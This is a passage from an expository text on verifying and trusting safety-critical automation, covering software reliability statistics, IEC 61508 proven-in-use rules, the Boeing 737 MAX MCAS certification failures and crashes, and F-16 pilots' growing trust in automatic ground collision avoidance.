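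Prior knowledge can replace some of the testing. In a simple version of the formula, a prior belief counts as *b* hours of successful running, and after *t* hours of testing without a failure, the median time to the next failure is *b* + *t*. Someone who wants a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand needs a prior worth 999,000 hours, so they must believe nearly the whole claim before the test begins.

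In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than a one-in-a-billion chance per hour. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take about 114 years to appear.

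Engineers have looked for ways to shorten the test. Reliability growth models use the times between failures, as programmers find and repair faults, to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. But common faults show up early and rare ones remain. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testers had to run a program for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure to reach the reliability it had after 40 failures, and 70 times to reach the reliability it had after 130. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the reliability growth of six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault that kept each program from meeting the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

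Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the failures tend not to be independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million test cases and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For more reliable programs, it is hard to test whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would overrate the system's reliability by a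 factor of several hundred.

These results apply to systems that respond to new inputs many times a second, such as flight controls. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target needs only about 1.3 years of testing. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Faster computers have also made very long simulated tests practical. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this raises doubts about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the outputs right or wrong can be trusted. They add that they never proposed one numerical limit for all systems. How much testing is feasible depends on the system and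 the claim. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless car needs to drive.

### When a standard accepts a track record

IEC 61508 is an international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level limits the probability of failure, per demand for functions that act on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and per hour for functions that run continuously. The table lists these limits with the failure-free records that Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate for 95% confidence.

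| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour, below | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

A widely used product can collect such hours quickly. A thousand copies in constant use reach three million hours in about four months. The standard therefore lets manufacturers argue that an existing component is "proven in use", even if it was not developed or assessed under the standard.

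The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) requires, among other things, a formal system for recording failures and separating safe ones from dangerous ones, a record of hours in use, evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable, and records of every firmware revision. According to Cristal Standards (2026), the design must also not have changed significantly during the period of use. The Therac-20's code would have met none of the main conditions when AECL reused it. The company had adapted the code, the new machine lacked the protective circuits, and nobody had recorded the blown fuses as software failures.

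Sources disagree about how similar the old and new conditions must be. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software that was not*, a manufacturer's guide, reports the standard's wording as the same or "sufficiently close". Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the statistics hold only if the inputs follow an identical distribution. They give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, a perfect record in the old application can't be used to predict the resulting failures, however similar the inputs are otherwise.

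Hardly any real record could meet their standard. In their example, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3, where the table requires 30 million. They reject the claim because each trial is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, with every input and its timing, and the same sequence will almost never occur twice. In practice an assessor has to judge which differences between runs matter, and an assessor of the Therac-25 would probably not have included an experienced operator's typing speed.

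For software, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) restricted proven-in-use claims to SIL 1 and SIL 2. It also warned that hidden internal states can change what software does even under identical conditions. The Yakima counter was such a state, so an operator could prepare two patients in the same way and the machine would check the turntable for one but not the other.

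At higher levels, IEC 61508 relies largely on recommended development methods, which become more demanding as the level rises. Aviation's software assurance levels work similarly. Littlewood and Strigini call it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still had no agreement on what reliability one may claim for a system on the basis of those methods.

### What an argument about the design can add

A clean record proves more when there are independent reasons to think the design is sound. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that good development practice is best understood as evidence that software may contain no relevant faults. They call the probability that it contains none its "probability of perfection". Conservative Bayesian methods combine this probability with test results, without assuming more about the failure rate than an expert is willing to state. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative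 Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops one such method, which starts from an expert's claim and the expert's confidence in it.

Suppose reviewers are 90% sure that a program contains no dangerous fault, and make no assumption about its failure probability *q* per trial if it does contain one. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next trial fails is:

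0.1 × *q*(1 − *q*)^*n* ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)^*n*)

The worst case is a *q* of about 1/*n*, because a much larger *q* would probably have caused a failure already and a much smaller one adds little risk. The resulting chance of failure is about 0.04/*n*, compared with about 1/*n* for an observer who starts from ignorance, so the review cuts the necessary testing by a factor of 25. Showing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in the next hour would take 40 million hours without a failure, or about four and a half years on a thousand machines. If the reviewers were 99% sure, the same machines would need about five months.

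The saving depends on the reviewers' confidence being justified. The past success of the development method can help justify it. If a method has produced an adequate system in all *n* of its previous uses, and there is no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give a chance of only about 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes in a row. The new project must also resemble the old ones, and the field has no accepted measure of how similar two software projects are. Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong or incomplete.

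A prior belief helps only if contrary evidence can still change it. AECL's engineers also had a strong prior belief that the Therac-25 was safe, and they assigned very small probabilities to failures in their fault tree. When patients reported burns, the company used that belief to reject the reports.

Correcting a program can introduce a new fault, so the hours it ran before the correction are evidence of its reliability afterwards only to the extent that its behaviour stayed the same. The FDA told AECL to repeat its rigorous testing after every modification of the Therac-25's software, which the company had not planned to do. The same problem arises with AI models that developers update often.

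The eventual remedy for the Therac-25 relied on added hardware rather than on proof that the software was reliable. An FDA official wrote that the agency could not possibly find all of the software's potential failure modes. The hardware AECL had to add included a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse and a device that monitors the turntable's position independently of the computer. Such protection lowers the reliability that has to be demonstrated for the software. Suppose an interlock fails to act once in 1,000 times, for reasons unrelated to the software's errors. The software can then make a dangerous error once in a million hours and still meet a target of one accident in a billion hours. Showing that takes three million hours without such an error instead of three billion. Unrelated failures are more plausible for a simple circuit and a program than for two programs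 written to the same specification, but engineers still have to check that the circuit works and record each time it acts.

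## The Boeing 737 MAX: a certificate that users rely on without seeing

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in March 2017. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes a sensor gave false readings, and a flight-control function that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual repeatedly pushed the nose down.

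The Therac-25's clearance rested mainly on its resemblance to machines already on sale, whereas an airliner's certificate rests on years of analysis and testing. Certifying the MAX took almost five years. Passengers never see the certificate, and few could interpret it.

### How regulators certify an airliner

A type certificate approves a design. Each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. Boeing did this for the MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA certified in 1967.

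The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the regulations. Its engineers list the ways each function could fail and class each failure by its effect. These classes then determine the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The table gives the limits that engineers commonly use for large aircraft.

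| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives for the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or a heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

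A fleet of 250 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, completes 2,000 flight hours daily. At these limits, the fleet would have a given major failure about every 50 days and a given catastrophic one about every 1,400 years. Regulators tolerate the rate for major failures because they expect crews to cope. They also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure.

The last two columns come from DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software. Because tests cannot show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, DO-178C sets no failure rate. It sets objectives for planning, writing, reviewing and testing the software. At higher levels, people who did not write the software must do more of the checking. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.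 A fifth level, E, has no objectives and covers software that cannot affect safety.

Most of this work checks the program against its requirements. If the requirements are wrong, a program can meet every objective and still do something dangerous.

US law lets the FAA delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private parties, and Boeing holds such a delegation. Some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply, while Boeing pays their salaries. An FAA office oversees the representatives and makes other decisions itself.

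The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) says that most aviation regulators delegate in this way because it gives them access to expertise. The FAA set up the review after the crashes, with an independent chair and members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities.

### Why people can rely on checks they never see

A passenger who knows nothing about hazard classes still has good reasons to board. Independent investigators examine crashes, and under international rules the country where a crash happens normally leads the inquiry, with help from the country that designed the aircraft. In the United States, the investigator (the NTSB) is separate from the regulator (the FAA). The NTSB told the Senate that it neither sets operating standards nor certifies anyone, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. But it can only recommend changes,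 and the FAA decides whether to adopt them.

Manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures to regulators even when nobody is hurt. Pilots, mechanics and repair shops need licences, which regulators can withdraw. Regulators can also ground every aircraft of a type at once. The hospitals that used the Therac-25 had little of this protection.

The record of this system is very good. In the five years before the review, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. But nearly all of that record came from older aircraft. People who boarded a MAX were trusting airliners as a category, which Lee and See consider a fragile basis for trust.

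### What MCAS did

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software in the flight control computer. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in a different position, and Boeing found that they tended to raise the nose when the angle of attack was already high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS was meant to counteract this tendency, as follows:

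1. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. MCAS used only one of them at a time.
2. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and the reading rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they had done so, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

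If the sensor was working, the cycle ended once the nose came down, but a sensor stuck at a high value could make the cycle continue for as long as the pilots kept correcting it.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016 it extended the function to low speeds and gave it more authority to move the stabilizer, to meet certification requirements for the aircraft's behavior near a stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said the system had gone from relatively benign to much more aggressive. It also found that Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without checking closely enough whether they still applied, much as AECL had reused the Therac-20's code.

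### The pilot in the safety calculation

Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS as "major". It assumed that pilots would notice the movement quickly, pull back on the control column, correct the trim and, if the problem continued, follow an existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer. The checklist told them to use two switches to cut power to the stabilizer's motor. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond immediately.

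Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but it moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a failed sensor. A false angle-of-attack reading on the MAX also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The crews of the two aircraft that crashed therefore had to handle several problems at once, rather than the one clear problem that Boeing had simulated. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assessment had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect pilots' responses.

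Boeing already had evidence against its assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, contains much of what investigators learned about the company's internal decisions. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its political judgements need some caution, but it follows an 18-month investigation and relies heavily on Boeing's own documents. In a simulator session in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed pilots would respond within four. The finding appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots.

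The safety of the design depended heavily on how often crews would respond too slowly, which a single slow response cannot establish. Suppose that false readings activate MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a major failure, and that one crew in 100 fails to respond in time. The aircraft would then crash once in 10 million hours, 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. Nobody had a good way to support such a figure. The NTSB notes that a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that no methods existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

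Accounts differ on how thoroughly Boeing re-evaluated the system after giving it more authority. According to the NTSB, pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator and Boeing left the hazard classification unchanged. The House Committee found that Boeing had neither re-evaluated the system nor analysed the effects of single and multiple failures. The two accounts can partly be reconciled, because the simulator work did not include a failed sensor and so could not show what would happen if one failed.

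### The two crashes

The day before the first crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the plane's next flight, the sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and helped the crew. The captain cut the power to the stabilizer's motor, and the crew adjusted the trim by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain reported several of the warnings but did not mention cutting the power.

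The next crew therefore took off on 29 October 2018 without the most useful information about their aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time, but not fully the last few times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, and the fleet kept flying. The new text described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to switch off the stabilizer's motor and leave it off.

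On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX with no known faults took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than its right one. After MCAS activated a second time, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder registered two brief electric trim corrections by the pilots, which suggests they had restored power to the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

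Some commentators blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. But three of the four pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and experienced American pilots had praised Ethiopian Airlines' training. Most of the captains' experience came from earlier models, which had no MCAS.

The MAX's safety record could not have revealed the problem in time. If an average of 100 aircraft made five flights a day during the 17 months before the first crash, they completed about 260,000 flights without a fatal accident. Under the 3/*n* rule used for the Therac-25, that record rules out only crash rates above one in 87,000 flights, about 30 times the worldwide average. Even the first crash was weak statistical evidence, because an aircraft of average safety would have had an 8 to 10% chance of at least one crash in that many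 flights. If the fleet had reached 500,000 flights by March 2019, the chance of two or more crashes at the average rate was only 1 to 2%. Investigators could learn more from the first crash's flight recorders than from the crash count, because the recorders showed what the stabilizer had done.

### What the standard allowed

The standard itself had gaps. The rule for changed products lets a manufacturer leave unaffected parts of an aircraft under older regulations, and the MAX had to meet a mixture of requirements dating back as far as 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. The rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects, the interaction between systems or the people flying the aircraft.

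The FAA also excused the MAX from having a central alerting system, which displays faults and helps crews decide which to deal with first. These systems had been common on newly certified aircraft since 1982, but the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that adding one would be impractical and too expensive. The House Committee suggested such a system might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

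Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as clear evidence that the regulatory system was flawed, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also concluded that compliance does not necessarily ensure safety, because regulations cannot anticipate every way complex systems interact. But it did not accept that the MAX had complied in every respect, and asked the FAA to re-examine three requirements, including the one on stall tests.

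### What the checkers missed

A better standard would have helped little if the people applying it did not understand the design. Boeing did not keep its certification documents up to date as MCAS changed, and the documents it submitted to the FAA did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few specialists, some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the aircraft, and it delegated a high percentage of the approvals. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, though it did not object to the percentage of delegated approvals in itself.

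Michael Teal, Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX, told the House Committee that when he approved the redesign of MCAS, he did not know that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it.

Some authorized representatives noticed problems. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, one raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation, but colleagues discounted the concerns and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

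Staff at the regulator had doubts too. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety organisation from early 2020, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much to industry. People who respond to such surveys may be unusually dissatisfied, and this one came after the crashes. Still, these respondents could see the checks from inside, and many distrusted the process more than passengers had reason to.

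Checks on individual aircraft also failed. The approved design included an alert that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, because the software made it work only with an optional display. Boeing missed the fault when it tested the software in 2015 and found it in August 2017. The company then planned to wait until 2020 to fix it, and an authorized representative agreed. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft that did not match their certificate.

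### What pilots were told

On 30 March 2016, hours after its managers approved the redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

Boeing had strong financial reasons to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options for 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".

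The manual was also wrong about the disagreement alert. A year after discovering the fault, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that explained how the alert worked, without mentioning that it did not work on Lion Air's aircraft. Pilots who saw no alert could reasonably have taken this as evidence that their sensors agreed.

Telling pilots more would probably have helped the Lion Air crew, who had to identify an undisclosed system while several alarms were active. It was not enough for the Ethiopian Airlines crew, who flew after the FAA had published its warning and seem to have followed part of the procedure. Better information about a dangerous system can bring people's trust closer to the right level, but they may still be unable to control the system when it fails.

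### How the MAX returned to service

The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had rewritten MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. The system now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer so far that pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column. These changes made safety depend less on how quickly a pilot reacts. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

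Foreign regulators no longer relied on the FAA's judgment alone. Good Morning America reported that authorities and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London in September 2020 to review the proposed training. The FAA had separately asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review to examine the original certification of the flight controls, and had said that the review's findings would not decide when the aircraft flew again.

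The NTSB also asked the FAA to make manufacturers of other airliners consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the board had found a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX and the experience of crews who faced many alarms at once.

### Whether distrust changed behaviour

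People can distrust an aircraft and still fly on it. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, knew more about the factory than any passenger could. In June 2018, before either crash, he wrote to the general manager about production pressure and quality, saying, "I'm hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane."

Surveys of whether travellers would fly on a MAX measure an attitude, or at most an intention. They can exaggerate the effect on behaviour because the question draws attention to the aircraft, while someone booking a flight may think mainly about the price and departure time. Bookings can understate the effect, since passengers who don't know which aircraft they will be on have not shown that they trust it. A simple comparison is even harder because the MAX returned in late 2020, when the pandemic had already emptied many flights on all types of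 aircraft. A better test would compare informed passengers' bookings for a MAX and another aircraft on the same route, at similar times and fares.

Airline orders and aircraft production offer indirect evidence of whether passengers avoided the MAX. In October 2019, while the aircraft was grounded, Southwest had 246 firm orders for it, up from 200 in January 2017. Some of the increase may have come before the crashes, and contracts and a lack of alternatives make it hard for airlines to switch. But Boeing has since raised production of the MAX repeatedly, which would make little sense if passengers were avoiding it in large numbers. Distrust does not seem to have stopped airlines from buying the aircraft, though these figures cannot show how many travellers chose another flight.

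### Boeing's delegated authority in 2025 and 2026

After the second crash, the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month.

The FAA returned the authority to Boeing in steps. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors took turns issuing the certificates, a week at a time. In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue all of them (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The agency said that production quality findings over the previous eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. FAA inspectors would continue to oversee the factories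 and could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). By that summer the production limit had risen to 47 planes a month.

Alternating the inspectors let the FAA compare Boeing's checks with its own, which is better evidence than a promise to improve. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them, and they may behave differently now that the comparison has ended. Similar findings from the two groups also don't rule out defects that both missed. Most importantly, the inspectors checked whether each aircraft matched its approved design and was fit to fly. MCAS was part of that design, so even a perfect inspection of this kind would have passed it.

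Approval of new designs is a separate process. The FAA certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after years of delay, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA approved the larger MAX 10 in October, which triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. The MAX 10's first customer, the Canadian airline WestJet, still had to wait for approval from Canada's regulator. In early December, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reported that the regulator expected to give it within weeks.

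## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16: how pilots came to trust it

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes control of a fighter jet just before it would hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force introduced it on F-16s in September 2014. Like MCAS on the 737 MAX, it can override the person flying. But F-16 pilots know about the system, can see when it is about to act and can switch it off, so they can form their own opinion of it. Researchers interviewed and surveyed the pilots over several years to learn how their opinions changed.

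The system guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. Weber (2024), writing for the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from an association of air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" to the system among pilots, despite its potential to save their lives.

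### How the system works

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe five steps:

1. A navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The software projects the aircraft's path across the map.
3. It works out a profile of the ground ahead from the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
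4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The pilot regains control as soon as the threat has passed.

Two arrowheads, called chevrons, appear on the pilot's head-up display when the software detects a possible collision. They move towards each other as the danger grows, and the system takes over when they meet.

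### Why preventing crashes came third

The designers ranked three principles in this order: "do no harm", "do not impede" and "avoid collision" (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). The system first had to avoid endangering the pilot or the aircraft, then avoid interfering with the mission, and lastly prevent crashes.

This order makes sense because impending crashes are rare and pilots can turn the system off. Suppose a pilot without the system would hit the ground on one flight in 100,000, and the system takes over needlessly on one flight in 1,000. It would then take over needlessly about 100 times for every crash it prevented. If one pilot in ten got annoyed and switched it off, and those pilots were as likely to crash as the rest, even a system that caught every impending crash would prevent only 90% of them. The designers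 of Auto GCAS aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, which would save more lives as long as nearly everyone left the system on.

The designers also had to find out when pilots would consider a takeover needless. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accepted a hard pull-up if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. Engineers call this interval the nuisance budget. An aircraft at 450 knots covers about 350 metres in that time.

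No warning system can meet this limit, because even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper recovery. The warning would have to come at least half a second earlier than pilots will accept, and an unconscious pilot could not respond to one. The designers therefore automated the recovery. The 1.5 seconds also had to allow for errors in the terrain map, the aircraft's estimated position and the predicted pull-up.

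Experience with older systems supported this decision. A study for the US Defense Department in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite the many ground warning systems added to aircraft. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalled that the old system usually warned late and sometimes gave false calls to pull up.

### What test pilots and engineers thought

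Development began in 1984, so some test pilots and engineers already knew the system well when it entered service. Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led a study of both groups from 2012 to 2014. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for the pilots. Fifteen test pilots, who had worked with Auto GCAS for a median of two and a half years, completed questionnaires and interviews. Fifteen engineers answered a survey, and 12 of them were also interviewed.

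The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, but also because they had seen it work in tests, could tell from the chevrons when it was about to act, and recognised the pull-up as the one they had learned in training. They said that their good opinion of the engineering and management teams had increased their trust before they flew with the system, and that they were more likely to trust a new technology if it was presented by a fellow pilot than by a manager or an engineer.

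Eleven pilots marked their past and present trust on a graph with the system's capability on one axis and their trust on the other. A diagonal line showed where trust would match capability. Most pilots had trusted the system too little at first, and their present trust was close to the line but still slightly below it. The engineers' marks followed a similar path. Both groups described a "healthy skepticism" that their professions had taught them.

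These marks are weaker evidence of calibration than they appear because each person reported both their trust and their estimate of the system's capability. Someone who badly misjudged the system could still place a mark on the diagonal. Koltai and colleagues also acknowledge that the pilots' answers may have been more positive because they had helped to develop or test Auto GCAS.

### How operational pilots' trust changed

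A larger study followed the system into ordinary squadrons. Researchers planned visits to air bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and sent out a large survey in April 2015, according to Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*. The psychologist Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory summarised the results from about 500 F-16 pilots in *Trust Research in AFRL* (2021):

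| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Level of trust | Had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and were often confused about it. Some units flew with it off, or turned it off for formation flights. Early errors caused uncertainty, and whether they damaged trust depended on how pilots explained them. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) found in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that pilots who attributed faults to hardware could keep trusting the system. This distinction is only partly reassuring, because a pilot needs both the hardware and the software to work. When a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, for example,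 the software was following its design.

The test community's good reputation and the strong case for the system's benefits helped build pilots' trust in that first year. Many pilots had never experienced an activation, but they knew that people with relevant expertise had tested the system. Developers had carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries during a project in 2010, as Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports, and later adjusted the software to reduce needless activations.

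Lyons found that by the second year, performance was the main influence on trust and stories of saves had spread throughout the pilot community. Trust still rose, although pilots were increasingly worried about a new kind of nuisance activation. By the third year they understood the problem, could predict it and knew a fix was coming. Similarly, the operators of the pasteurising plant lost less trust when an error was constant than when it was random.

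Nuisance activations seem to have remained uncommon. In *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, Lyons told Giardina that pilots at first disliked giving up control but learned that the system could save their lives, and that "it does not interfere very often".

### Saves that most pilots only heard about

The first save the Air Force credited to Auto GCAS was of an F-16 over Syria in February 2015. The most influential came in May 2016, when a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The Air Force later declassified the cockpit video. According to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the student and his instructor visited Edwards Air Force Base to meet the engineers and test pilots. Lyons called this save the "tipping point" for trust in the second year, and by the third the video was "kind of legendary".

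Saves are too rare for most pilots to have firsthand experience of one. The tenth came in July 2020, almost six years after the system entered service, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. The laboratory's most recent official count, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives a total of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the manufacturer may have included a more recent save.

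A well-documented save is much stronger evidence that Auto GCAS works than an uneventful flight, because almost every flight without the system also ends safely. When an unconscious pilot is diving towards the ground and the aircraft recovers by itself, it is fairly clear that it would otherwise have crashed. Other pilots can watch the video and compare the situation with their own flying, rather than rely on a general assurance that the system is safe.

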